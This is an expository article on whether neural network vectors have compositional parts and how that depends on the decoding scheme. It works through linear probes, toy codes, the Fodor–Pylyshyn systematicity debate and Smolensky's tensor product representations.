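# Compositional structure in neural network representations and its dependence on the decoding scheme

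## How one vector can be read as having parts

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence, into an output by passing lists of numbers, called vectors, through a series of layers. Roughly, each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. The vector that a network produces for an input at a given layer and position is its representation of that input.

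The parts of a sentence are its words and the positions they occupy. A vector has no obvious parts except its individual numbers, which need not correspond to words. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) examines seven language models whose vectors have between 1,600 and 5,376 entries each. Researchers disagree about whether such vectors have parts that correspond to the parts of the input, and about how much the answer depends on how one reads the vectors.

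The question comes from the study of language. According to the principle of compositionality, what a complex expression means depends only on what its parts, or constituents, mean and on how they are put together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) extends the idea to road signs, where an arrow or a red slash contributes much the same meaning to each sign it appears on. But to apply the principle, one must first decide what the constituents are. Nefdt and Potts (2024), in *Compositionality*, note that "sleeps" can count as one part, or as "sleep" plus a present tense. They also describe a 1994 proof by Zadrozny that one can recast any assignment of meanings as a compositional one, given sufficiently abstract meanings. The principle therefore rules nothing out unless we limit what may count as a part and how parts may combine, and much the same is true of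 vectors.

An encoder produces a representation, and a decoder is any function that maps a representation to a statement about what it encodes. The network's own later layers are one decoder. An analyst can build others, most often a linear probe, which is a classifier that multiplies each entry of the vector by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, say this method was at its peak between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used probes to look for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length in network activations. The boundary between encoder and decoder depends on the layer under study. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, note that the same is true of brains. When a researcher studies the next region downstream instead, processing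 that belonged to the decoder becomes part of the encoder.

### Two codes for four strings

Take the strings AA, AB, BA and BB, and two encoders that each turn a string into a pair of numbers.

| String | Slot code | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| AA | (0,0) | (0,0) |
| AB | (0,1) | (1,1) |
| BA | (1,0) | (1,0) |
| BB | (1,1) | (0,1) |

In the slot code, each letter has its own coordinate, with 0 for A and 1 for B. In the mixed code, the second coordinate still gives the second letter, but the first coordinate is 1 exactly when the two letters differ. Recovering the first letter therefore requires both coordinates. It is B when exactly one of them is 1, a function called exclusive-or. Both codes give each string a different pair of coordinates, so they hold the same information.

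A linear decoder computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b from the coordinates x₁ and x₂, and outputs "B" when the total is positive. On the slot code, it can recover either letter. For example, w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0 and b = −½ recover the first. On the mixed code, no choice of weights recovers the first letter. The total would have to be positive at (1,0) and (0,1), so the sum of those two totals, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, would be positive. The total would also have to be zero or less at (0,0) and (1,1), but those two totals have the same sum, which therefore could not be positive. A small non-linear decoder can recover the first letter by computing |x₁ − x₂|, which is 1 when the letter is B and 0 when it is A. A network can compute this with two units that replace negative numbers with zero.

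The codes also differ in their arithmetic. In the slot code, E(AA) + E(BB) = E(AB) + E(BA), since both sides equal (1,1). This equation must hold in any code where each letter in each position makes a fixed contribution and the contributions add, because each letter occurs once in each position on either side. It fails in the mixed code, where the left side is (0,1) and the right side is (2,1). Changing the first letter from A to B has no constant effect in that code, since it moves the vector by (1,0) when the second letter is A and by (−1,0) when it is B.

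Equations of this sort can hold in trained networks. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) trained small recurrent networks, which take in a sequence one item at a time, to copy or reverse strings of digits. They combined the vectors for three strings to predict the vector for a fourth, as in ⟨2 1 7⟩ − ⟨3 1 0⟩ + ⟨3 5 0⟩ ≈ ⟨2 5 7⟩, and the nearest candidate was the right string 99.2% of the time. But networks also have to compute non-linear features, such as exclusive-or, and *Representation biases* (2025) describes how these leave a different pattern in the representation. As a result, common analyses can highlight only some of the features that a network uses.

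### The three choices in a decoding scheme

Whether the mixed code has the first letter as a part is undefined until the analyst chooses which parts to look for, which class of functions may read them, and what counts as success. Together, these three choices make up a decoding scheme.

Whether a code has one coordinate per part depends on which parts are chosen. Each string can also be identified uniquely by its second letter and whether its two letters differ. With these as the parts, the mixed code has one coordinate per part, and the matching equation becomes E(AA) + E(AB) = E(BB) + E(BA). This holds in the mixed code, where both sides are (1,1), and fails in the slot code, where they are (0,1) and (2,1). Any reason to prefer letters over differences must come from outside the vectors, perhaps from what the network has to do with the strings.

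With longer strings the analyst also needs a role scheme, a hypothesis about which positions the representation distinguishes. *Uncovering compositional structure in neural networks*, an online demonstration by McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, illustrates this with numerals. The equation 462 − 62 = 439 − 39 is true because a digit's value in a whole number depends on its position from the right. Putting a decimal point in front of each numeral makes the equation false, because a digit's value then depends on its position from the left. The equation .462 − .46 = .392 − .39 does hold for decimals.

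An analyst who allows only linear decoders will not find the first letter in the mixed code, but one who also allows an absolute value will. The usual worry about more flexible decoders is that they can compute a feature themselves instead of reading it from the code. *Use and usability* (2026) points out that, with a sufficiently complicated and specialised decoder, one could say that the retina already represents which object a person is looking at, much as an encrypted file represents its contents for whoever holds the key. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) cautions that if a probe can approximate any function, its success may reflect its own power. Kriegeskorte and Douglas justify linear decoders on the grounds that a single downstream neuron with enough incoming connections could read out the same information. Neuroscientists call information in that form "explicit".

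Strict decoders can miss features, however. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) analyzes a code that packs two features, each present with probability p, into a single number, using positive values for one and negative values for the other. A decoder that separates the positive and negative parts fails only when both features occur and cancel out. At p = 1%, it accounts for about 99% of the variance in each feature, while the best linear decoder accounts for half, however small p is. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also concludes.

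*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested increasingly flexible decoders on 72 pairings of a language model with a task. The model's own output layer, applied to earlier activations, recovered the answer in 61 pairings. Adding a learned linear adjustment recovered it in one more, and a small non-linear network in another five. None of these decoders found the answer in the remaining five, but adding a task-specific vector to the activations still steered the model to it, with success rates between 0.46 and 0.90.

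Changing only the test of success can change whether a variable counts as decodable. The best linear decoder for the first letter of the mixed code answers "B" unless both coordinates are 0, so it gets three of the four strings right and errs only on AB. It passes if the test is doing better than guessing. But a linear function fitted by least squares to the labels 0 and 1 returns ½ for every string and explains none of the variance, so it fails if the test is variance explained. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) defines decodability as a joint property of a representation, a family of readouts and a tolerance for error. Its definition of encoding involves no reader and requires only that the representation and the variable share more than some minimum amount of information.

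The test also needs new examples. Kriegeskorte and Douglas observe that a decoder trained to tell one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog should succeed even on signals from the retina, so a claim about the categories has to be tested on other cats and dogs. For strings, the equivalent test uses a new combination of letters. If contributions add, the codes for AA, AB and BA predict that E(BB) = E(AB) + E(BA) − E(AA). This gives (1,1) in the slot code, which is correct, and (2,1) in the mixed code, where the true value is (0,1).

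### Reading out and rebuilding

The decoders so far map the network's vector to a part. One can also go in the other direction by assigning a vector to each hypothesised part, adding these vectors, and checking whether the sum matches the network's vector. For the slot code, the match is exact if B in first position gets (1,0), B in second position gets (0,1), and A gets (0,0) in either position. For the mixed code, the best fit of this kind gets the second coordinate right but gives every string a first coordinate of ½, so AA and BA get the same vector.

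Rebuilding the vector from its parts is a more demanding test, because a part can be easy to read while accounting for very little of the vector. If the slot code gains a third coordinate that is 10 when the letters differ and 0 otherwise, a linear decoder that gives this coordinate zero weight still reads both letters without error, but separate contributions from the two letters now explain only about 2% of the variance. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) raises this concern about vision models. Any sufficiently rich set of features, even a random one, eventually permits a linear readout, so a probe can be accurate whether the probed factors dominate the representation or sit inside a much larger curved shape. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues distinguish the structure *in* vectors, which probes find, from the structure *of* vectors, which rebuilding tests.

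In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) used probes to recover the speaker's identity from a speech model, wav2vec2, with 94.5% accuracy, and the speech sound with 70.3%. The two scores aren't on a common scale, so they don't show that the speaker shapes the vectors more than the sound does. To compare features, Shen and colleagues instead predict the activations from all the candidate features at once, then drop one set of features and measure how much the error grows. This also helps with correlated features. Many words almost always belong to one grammatical category, so a probe for category may be detecting the word. If dropping the category labels while keeping the words doesn't increase the error, the labels add nothing to the prediction beyond what the words provide.

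Another test, used by McCoy and colleagues, is to put the rebuilt vector in place of the original and check whether the network's later layers still produce the right output. The rebuilt mixed code would fail, since |x₁ − x₂| is now ½ for every string. Passing the test doesn't show which role scheme the network uses, because a richer scheme can reproduce a simpler one. For example, a scheme that counts positions from both ends would fit a network that counts only from the left.

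### Behaviour, representation and processing

Calling a network "compositional" can mean that it behaves compositionally, that its representations are composed of parts, or that its processing uses those parts. Nefdt and Potts draw a similar distinction for people, between outcome, state and process compositionality.

Correct output alone does not show which code a network uses. If the task is to print the string it was given, either code lets the network print all four strings correctly, given suitable later layers. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) recounts an older version of the problem from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who imagined a language with ten names, ten predicates and a hundred possible sentences. One speaker might know the twenty words and a rule for combining them, while another might have learned each sentence separately, and the two would agree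 on every sentence. Evans proposed introducing a new name in one sentence and testing whether the speaker understands it with the other predicates. One could also, in principle, examine the speaker's internal workings. Conversely, *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) points out that a network with well-structured representations may still behave unsystematically if a later component cannot exploit them.

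Testing whether a network uses a part in its processing requires an intervention, which means changing the activations during a run to see how this affects the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends altering or removing the decoded information, because a variable can be decodable without playing any part in the behaviour. If we copy the first coordinate of the vector for BA into the vector for AB, the slot code gives (1,1) and the network prints BB, as it should if that coordinate carries the first letter. In the mixed code, both vectors already have a 1 there, so copying it changes nothing. If a network held the slot code but its later layers used a duplicate stored elsewhere, a probe on the slot code would succeed perfectly, but copying the coordinate would not change the output.

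Correct answers can come from different kinds of processing even within one model. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, gave two-step tasks to a Llama 3 language model with three billion parameters. When it translated a word's antonym into Spanish, the English antonym became readable in the middle layers before the Spanish word did. When it correctly gave the birth year of a film's director, no trace of the director appeared before the answer. This absence is relative to the decoder, here mainly the model's own output layer, although a second decoding method and an intervention gave similar results.

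### Four views

Four views of what it takes for a vector to have parts recur in this literature. The first is that constituents must be physically present, so a representation of AB has A as a part only if something that stands for A occurs whenever the representation of AB does. The second is that networks bind fillers to roles, so the vector is a sum of tensor products, each of which multiplies a vector for an element by a vector for its position. The third is that the vector is a sum of independent features, each a separately meaningful direction. Researchers often look for these directions with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild each vector from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. The fourth is that structure exists only relative to a decoder, so a vector has parts only once someone has specified which functions may read it, including which alignment maps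 may translate its activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm.

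## The view that constituents must be physically present

This view is modeled on the digital computer. When a computer stores the formula "A&B", its memory contains an instance of "A" that an operation can find and copy. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the cognitive scientists Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that human thought must also work on representations with literal parts. Neural networks were then becoming popular as models of the mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn called systems with such representations Classical, in contrast to Connectionism, the rival approach that models thought with networks.

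Fodor and Pylyshyn define a Classical system as one that builds complex representations out of simpler ones, in line with the principle of compositionality, and whose operations depend on how the parts are arranged. For example, one operation might turn anything of the form P&Q into P, whether P is a single letter or a long formula. They also hold that when one symbol is part of another, some physical relation in the brain must correspond to "part of", and that the physical properties that encode the structure must be the ones that cause the behaviour.

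To show what a network lacks, Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two machines that infer A from A&B. One has a tape, and whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on it, the machine writes P. The other is a network in which a node labelled "A&B" excites a node labelled "A". The expression on the tape contains an "A", but in the network only the first node's label does, and changing the labels would not change the states the network goes through. In their view, spreading each node over many units makes no difference, because the physical parts of a pattern need not mean anything individually.

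Each coordinate of the slot code has its own meaning, but nothing in the code marks B in first position and B in second position as the same letter. Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss a similar proposal, in which "John loves Mary" becomes the set of features John-as-subject, loves and Mary-as-object. They object that a mind could then have a unit for John-as-subject and none for John-as-object. The sets are also ambiguous when a sentence has two clauses, since "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" has the same features as "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary". More specific features, such as being the one who loves Mary, would distinguish the two sentences, but a mind would then need about as many features as its language has sentences.

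### Systematicity and productivity

Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument starts from systematicity: the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others. No native speaker of English understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John". Someone who had memorised a phrase book could easily have such gaps, because one can learn any entry without the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain the difference by constituents. If "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, and a sentence can consist of a noun phrase, a verb and another noun phrase, then anyone who knows this can build both sentences from the same parts. They make the same argument about thoughts, including those of animals. They doubt that many animals can learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle, but not the one with the triangle larger than the square.

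An older argument starts from productivity, the ability to understand indefinitely many sentences, which a finite mind can have only by reusing parts. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland doubted that this ability is central to human thought, because people struggle with sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn attribute the difficulty to limited memory, noting that "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat" is also recursive but easy to understand. But every actual performance is finite, which makes it hard to settle whether an ability is unbounded, so they base their case on systematicity, which requires only an observation about pairs of sentences.

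That observation is more secure than the inference that constituents must be physically present. Fodor and Pylyshyn defend the inference by saying that no other explanation seems to be available, so their defense would fail if someone found one.

### The implementation dilemma

Both sides agreed that a network can run a symbol system, since an ordinary computer is itself a mass of simple elements that pass on excitation. Fodor and Pylyshyn therefore posed a dilemma, which *Systematicity redux* restates. If connectionism can't explain systematicity, it is inadequate as a theory of the mind. If it explains systematicity by implementing a Classical system, it only describes the hardware and is no alternative to the Classical theory.

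The second half of the dilemma depends on what "implementing" means. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, reserves the word for cases where the higher-level description is a complete and precise algorithmic account of how the system changes over time. Machine code implements the programming language Pascal in this sense. A network that symbols describe only approximately would not count as implementing a symbol system, so this half of the dilemma would not apply to it.

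Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, found a gap in the argument. Fodor and Pylyshyn start with a network that has one node per concept and assert that nothing changes when each concept is spread over many units. If that were true of every such network, it would also be true of networks that implement Turing machines, and everyone agrees that those can have compositional representations. Chalmers traces the mistake to the assumption that each concept has its own fixed set of units. In an implemented Turing machine, the same symbol can appear on different squares of the tape, and therefore on different units.

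One could close the gap by adding the premise that only systems with Classical constituents can be systematic. Chalmers replies that this assumes what the argument was supposed to prove, which seems right. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, add that connectionists had already made numerous attempts to build structured representations, so the two sides could not be disagreeing mainly about whether structure is needed. They still disagreed about whether a code can support systematic thought when the constituents are not literally in it.

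### The case against tensor products

The best-known candidate was the tensor product code, which Smolensky proposed in 1990 in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*. The code represents a structure as a sum of filler-role products. "Mary" has the same filler vector whether Mary loves or is loved, so the code avoids the problem of unrelated features. Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin replied in the same year that the code still has no real constituents.

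By their definition, one expression is a Classical constituent of another only if "the first is tokened whenever the second is tokened" (quoted in Aydede, *Language of Thought*), where tokening a symbol means producing a particular instance of it. For example, writing "Jack loves Jill" requires writing "Jack". But the sum of the vectors (2,1) and (1,−1) is (3,0), and a network whose units hold 3 and 0 holds neither of the original vectors. The components of a tensor product representation are therefore not Classical constituents under this definition.

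Fodor and McLaughlin also argue that because the components are not physically present, they can't cause anything, and no process can be sensitive to them. According to Aydede, they accuse Smolensky of confusing a representation that has constituent structure with one that merely represents such structure.

Their other objection is that a vector can be decomposed in indefinitely many ways. The vector (3,0), for example, is the sum of (2,1) and (1,−1), but also of (1,2) and (2,−2), and of infinitely many other pairs. Nothing in the vector favours whichever pair an analyst reports as its parts. This is the earliest form of the worry about decoding in the debate over neural networks. The mixed code raised the same problem, since one could take its parts to be letters or differences between letters, but here the problem arises even after the analyst has settled that the parts must add up to the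 whole.

Guarini answers that the network's wiring fixes the decomposition. Smolensky's network has connections that take in the vector for a role and return the filler bound to it. Classicists need a similar answer, because nothing in the string "Jack loves Jill" prevents a machine from cutting it into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". A machine finds the words only because it is built to treat spaces as boundaries. So the many-decompositions argument applies to symbols as well as vectors, although vectors allow far more decompositions. Both have definite parts only relative to something that reads them. Guarini's answer works best for designed networks. When a network learns its own weights, nobody knows beforehand which decomposition, if any, its later layers use.

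The objection that untokened constituents can't be causes is weaker than it looks. Suppose a network produces the vector (3,0) as the sum of (2,1) and (1,−1), and a later unit adds the vector's two entries. The entries of (1,−1) cancel, so the unit outputs 3, as it would for (2,1) alone. Replacing (2,1) with (4,1) changes the vector to (5,0) and the output to 5. The output therefore depends on that component even though the network never tokens it. But the unit would also output 3 if the component were (1,2), or any other pair of numbers that adds up to 3. The way a network uses a vector therefore rules out some decompositions but can leave many others possible.

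Smolensky replied, most fully in 1995, by separating explanation from causation. The constituents explain which function the network computes and why its abilities come in systematic groups. The causes are the activities of individual units, and constituents don't appear in the rules that govern those units. This reply gives up one of Fodor and Pylyshyn's demands, that symbol structure itself drive the process. Whether that loss is serious depends on whether an explanation has to name causes at the level where the system runs.

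### Compositional codes without literal parts

In 1990 the philosopher Tim van Gelder distinguished two ways for a code to be compositional. In concatenative compositionality, the whole contains instances of its parts, as a written sentence contains its words. Functional compositionality requires only general and reliable procedures for building the whole from the parts and for getting the parts back.

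Gödel numbering, a method from logic for turning formulas into whole numbers, is compositional only in the functional sense. Let A be 3 and B be 5, and encode a two-letter string as 2 to the power of its first letter times 3 to the power of its second. Then AB is 2³ × 3⁵ = 1,944 and BA is 2⁵ × 3³ = 864. The digits 3 and 5 appear in neither number, but factorising still recovers a unique string, because every whole number above 1 has only one prime factorisation. A code can therefore have a unique decomposition without literal parts, as long as something specifies the kind of decomposition.

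Jordan Pollack's recursive auto-associative memory (RAAM) showed that networks can learn a code of this sort. It compresses several vectors into one and is trained to reconstruct the originals from it. Because the compressed vector is the same size as each input, the network can feed it back in as part of a larger structure, and so encode whole trees. But Chalmers concedes that if every later process had to unpack the tree before using it, the network would in effect be implementing a symbol system.

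*Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong* (Chalmers, 1990) outlined an experiment meant to show that unpacking is unnecessary. It used 125 active sentences such as "John loves Michael", with five possible words in each of the three slots, and the 125 corresponding passives. Each word was a vector of 13 numbers, and a RAAM learned to compress each sentence into a single vector of the same size. Chalmers then trained a separate network, with 13 units in each of its three layers, to turn the vector for an active sentence directly into the vector for its passive. After training on 75 pairs, the network was tested on the other 50 active sentences, and every output decoded to the right passive. A network for the reverse task also made no errors.

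A network that had only memorised 75 unrelated pairs should have done no better than chance on the rest, so the result counts against Fodor and McLaughlin's claim that a process can respond only to parts that are physically present in the system. The test of new combinations was narrow, though. The RAAM had trained on all 250 sentences, so the 50 test sentences were new only to the second network. When Chalmers trained the RAAM on a sample of the sentences, it generalised poorly to the others. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* attributes this mainly to the codes chosen for the individual words, and reports 100% generalisation on Chalmers's original material. Also, because the 75 training sentences were drawn at random from 125, every name almost certainly appeared in both positions during training, so the network was not tested on names in new positions.

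The experiment is less conclusive about extraction. Chalmers's design has no separate stage that unpacks the sentence, but the network's middle layer might still extract the names while producing the passive. Perfect outputs wouldn't show whether it does. Finding out would require examining the middle layer, and the answer would depend on which decoders were allowed.

Chalmers concludes that such a network in no sense implements a Classical system. Aydede does not dispute the result but disagrees with this conclusion. Fodor and Pylyshyn defined the Classical view as one with structured representations and processes sensitive to that structure. Aydede argues that concatenation is only one way to build a system that fits this definition, and that a network that fits it by other means has a language of thought, even if a surprising one. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* likewise accepts that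 Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails, but holds that their conclusion survives the examples from Smolensky, van Gelder and Chalmers. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether the network models of the period had met the challenge.

Aydede's reading fits the original arguments better than the tokening rule does. Understanding both "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" requires the two representations to share parts that later processing can use, but those parts don't have to be side by side in memory. On that reading, the arguments require structure without requiring constituents to be physically present.

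### Whether either architecture guarantees systematicity

Fodor and McLaughlin had a further objection that would apply even to a network that handled structure perfectly. They wanted to know why minds must be systematic, as a matter of law, and showing that a network can be systematic doesn't explain this. Someone could wire a network to represent aRb if and only if it represents bRa, but they could equally wire it to represent aRb if and only if it represents zSq, or "The Last of the Mohicans".

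Guarini replies that this treats "connectionist architecture" as one very loose category. In Smolensky's more specific architecture, any available filler can combine with any available role. Chalmers points out that a human brain with different wiring might not be systematic either, but systematicity can still be a law about humans. The relevant question is what would happen under other conditions of development. A full explanation would therefore have to identify a property that makes networks systematic and explain why development reliably produces networks with it. Chalmers admits that connectionists had done only the first.

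The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa made the same demand of the Classical side. A Classical system can build its sentences from literal parts and still be unable to produce "the girl loves John", if its grammar allows only "John" before the verb and only "the girl" after it. Fodor and Pylyshyn avoid this by assuming that both phrases belong to one category, which may fill either position. They cite the psychologist Steven Pinker's evidence that children never treat the internal structure of noun phrases differently in the two positions. That is good evidence for the assumption, but it's a finding about children and doesn't follow from having constituents. Neither side derives systematicity from its architecture alone, so this objection gives no reason to prefer symbols to vectors.

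### Symbols as a rough description

Some connectionists rejected the demand for constituents. On their view, called eliminativism about symbols, talk of symbols and rules only roughly summarises what a mind or network does, and an accurate theory would describe units, connections and vectors instead. Rumelhart, for example, wanted a single process to produce both rule-like behaviour and exceptions to the rules. Similarly, a concept such as "cup" might correspond to a pattern over many finer features, including having a handle, and the pattern might shift with context. Smolensky agreed that descriptions in terms of concepts are only approximate, but gave symbols a larger role than the eliminativists did.

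Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that much of this criticism is misdirected. A Classical machine has to write its data explicitly, such as the structure of the sentence it is parsing, but its rules can be wired in, so the absence of written rules in a network doesn't refute the Classical view. They also argue that having a handle is not part of "cup" in the way that "Mary" is part of "John loves Mary". The handle helps define what a cup is, and a language could define words this way even if it had no complex expressions.

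Eliminativists can fairly say that human language isn't perfectly systematic. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves grant that it is uncertain how systematic natural languages are, and that idioms such as "kicked the bucket" are exceptions. But eliminativists still have to explain why the symbolic description works as well as it does, which they can't do just by calling it approximate.

Thomas Griffiths and colleagues argue in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) that the abilities to combine ideas, produce novelty and learn quickly used to be some of the strongest evidence for symbolic thought. Neural networks now show similar abilities, which they say undermines the inference from these abilities to symbols in the mind. A defender of the dilemma can still reply that such networks may have learned to implement a symbol system, which their abilities alone cannot rule out.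 Griffiths and colleagues still see a role for symbols in describing the abstract problems that minds have to solve, since the networks' training data come largely from symbolic systems such as human language.

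## The view that networks bind fillers to roles

A vector that represents a sentence has to encode which word is in which position. Adding up one vector per word doesn't do this, because "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same sum. Giving every combination its own unrelated vector, one for cats-as-subject and another for cats-as-object, does encode position, but it doesn't capture what the two combinations have in common, as Fodor and Pylyshyn complained. Cognitive scientists call this difficulty the binding problem.

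On the filler-role view, networks bind words to roles by something like multiplication. The word "cats" has the same vector wherever it occurs, the subject position has the same vector whichever word fills it, and the representation is a sum of products of word and role vectors. This would satisfy the demanding definition of systematicity in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, which requires a system that understands "Jo loves Sam" and "Sam loves Jo" to use the same representations of the words and roles in both sentences, and the same way of combining them.

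### Binding and unbinding

The tensor product of a filler vector f and a role vector r, written f ⊗ r, is a grid with one row for each entry of f and one column for each entry of r. Each cell holds the product of its two entries. Binding a filler to a role means computing this grid. Smolensky encodes a whole structure by adding up the grids for all its filler-role pairs:

E = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ

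Here f₁ is the vector for the first role's filler, and so on. For the two-letter strings, let the fillers be f_A = (1,0) and f_B = (0,1), and let the roles be r₁ = (1,0) for first position and r₂ = (1,1) for second position. To encode AB, we bind A to the first role, which gives a grid with rows (1,0) and (0,0), and B to the second role, which gives a grid with rows (0,0) and (1,1). Adding the two grids gives the encoding of AB, which has rows (1,0) and (1,1).

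| String | Top row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| AA | (2,1) | (0,0) |
| AB | (1,0) | (1,1) |
| BA | (1,1) | (1,0) |
| BB | (0,0) | (2,1) |

Unbinding recovers the filler of a chosen role using one unbinding vector per role, here u₁ = (1,−1) and u₂ = (0,1). The dot product r₁·u₁, which multiplies matching entries and adds the results, is 1, while r₂·u₁ is 0. Taking the dot product of each row of the grid with u₁ therefore keeps the first letter and cancels the second. For AB, the top row gives 1 and the bottom row gives 0, forming (1,0), the vector for A. With u₂, the rows give 0 and 1, forming the vector for B. Because each step is linear, Zhang and McCoy treat a linear probe as a form of unbinding.

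One can decode with the role vectors instead of the unbinding vectors, but the result then includes other fillers unless the role vectors are at right angles. For example, multiplying the grid for AB by r₁ gives (1,1), an equal mixture of A and B. Smolensky calculated how fast such errors build up when the role vectors have length 1 and point in random directions. With 100 entries per role vector, each other filler is mixed in with an average weight of about 0.08, so a structure could hold about 13 fillers before the combined errors were as large as the correct filler. This estimate is pessimistic, since errors of opposite sign partly cancel.

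Exact unbinding requires linearly independent role vectors, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose we add a third position with r₃ = (2,1), which equals r₁ + r₂. An unbinding vector for the first role would need a dot product of 1 with r₁ and 0 with both r₂ and r₃. This is impossible, because its dot product with r₃ is the sum of the other two, which is 1. The strings AAB and BBA also have the same grid, with (2,1) in both rows, so no decoder can tell them apart.

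Dependence isn't always this damaging. With r₃ = (1,3), the role vectors are still dependent, as any three vectors with two entries are, but all eight three-letter strings have different grids. No vector unbinds the first letter exactly, but multiplying the grid by (1,−0.4) gives the first letter's vector, plus 0.6 times the second letter's, minus 0.2 times the third's. The entry for A is then at least 0.8 when A comes first and at most 0.6 when it doesn't, so a linear classifier with a threshold of 0.7 identifies the first letter every time.

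A decoder also needs the role vectors, a condition stated explicitly in *Fully Distributed, Flexible Compositional Visual Representations via Soft Tensor Products* (Sun, Pagnucco and Song, 2024). A decoder that used the roles (1,0) and (0,1) instead would decode the first filler of AB as (1,1), which represents neither letter.

### Structures inside structures

Roles defined only by position can be ambiguous when a representation has to hold two structures at once. Smolensky points out that if the only roles are first and second position, the codes for the pairs ab and cd have the same sum as the codes for ad and cb. Fodor and Pylyshyn had raised the same ambiguity with "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally".

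Letting a whole structure fill a role solves this problem. The first clause then contributes John ⊗ subject ⊗ clause₁ and Mary ⊗ object ⊗ clause₁, and the second contributes Bill ⊗ subject ⊗ clause₂ and Sally ⊗ object ⊗ clause₂, along with the verbs. Exchanging Mary and Sally now changes the total. However, the representation grows with each level of nesting. If word vectors have 100 entries and role vectors have 10, a single clause takes 1,000 numbers and a sentence made of clauses takes 10,000.

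Smolensky also analyzed binary trees, in which every node that isn't a word has a left and a right branch. If the vectors for positions in the tree are linearly independent, one linear map turns the code for a tree into the code for its left branch, and another does the same for the right. Joining two trees is also linear. A network could therefore move a whole phrase by matrix multiplication without first recovering the words in it. This explains precisely how a process can depend on structure without first decoding it, which Chalmers's experiment with passives had only suggested.

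### A constraint that one can test

A trained network's layer has whatever width its designers chose, and its coordinates need not line up with the cells of a grid. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, therefore added a step to Smolensky's proposal. They list the cells of the grid as one long vector and multiply it by a matrix W, which can resize, stretch and rotate it. The version that McCoy and colleagues used in 2026 also adds a constant vector b:

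h = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ) + b

Suppose two inputs differ only in the filler of role r, which is f in the first and f′ in the second. Subtracting the first representation from the second cancels b and every filler-role pair that the inputs share, leaving W((f′ − f) ⊗ r). This difference doesn't depend on the other fillers, so replacing f with f′ in role r must always add the same vector.

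In the grids above, changing the first letter from A to B subtracts 1 from the first cell of the top row and adds 1 to the first cell of the bottom row, whether the second letter is A or B. The constraint also applies across strings of different lengths. For example, if roles are positions counted from the left, the codes must satisfy QMZ − QS + VS = VMZ.

This constraint leaves a code little freedom. There are 308,915,776 six-letter strings over a 26-letter alphabet. Once we know the vector for one string and the 150 differences that come from changing one of its letters at a time, the constraint determines the vectors for all the other strings.

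The constraint also limits what a linear reader can compute. Smolensky showed that a linear memory cannot attach arbitrary outputs to all four of the strings ax, by, bx and ay, because the codes for ax and by have the same sum as those for bx and ay. For example, no linear readout can give 1 for AA and BB and 0 for AB and BA. The mixed code, which violates the constraint, has a coordinate for this distinction. A network that must next compare two letters may therefore do better with a code that violates the constraint.

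Whether a code satisfies the constraint depends on the role scheme. Suppose a letter's role is the pair of neighbours on either side of it, as in Rumelhart and McClelland's 1986 model of the English past tense. In AB, the A has nothing before it and a B after it, and no other two-letter string has an A in that role. Changing either letter also changes the other letter's role, so no two of these strings differ only in one filler. Every code for two-letter strings, including the mixed code, therefore satisfies the constraint, and a perfect fit would be uninformative. Longer strings share neighbour roles, so the scheme can fail on them.

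### When the formula says nothing about shared parts

Even with a sensible role scheme, the constraint requires only that each filler-role pair make a fixed contribution, so the contributions of "cats" as subject and "cats" as object may have nothing in common.

This is clear when every filler and every role has a one-hot vector, which has a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. The grid for a pair then has a single 1, in a cell that no other pair uses, and multiplying the grid by W picks out one column of W. If W is free, that column can be any vector, so the formula gives each pair an arbitrary vector of its own, which is the account that the filler-role view was meant to replace. The same holds whenever the filler vectors are linearly independent and the role vectors are too, because their products are then also linearly independent and W can map each product to any vector.

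The slot code is a tensor product representation if A is the number 0, B is the number 1, and the roles are (1,0) and (0,1). Under this description, B in first position and B in second position share a filler. They can also be described as two unrelated features. Both descriptions fit the code perfectly, so a good fit does little to settle which one is correct.

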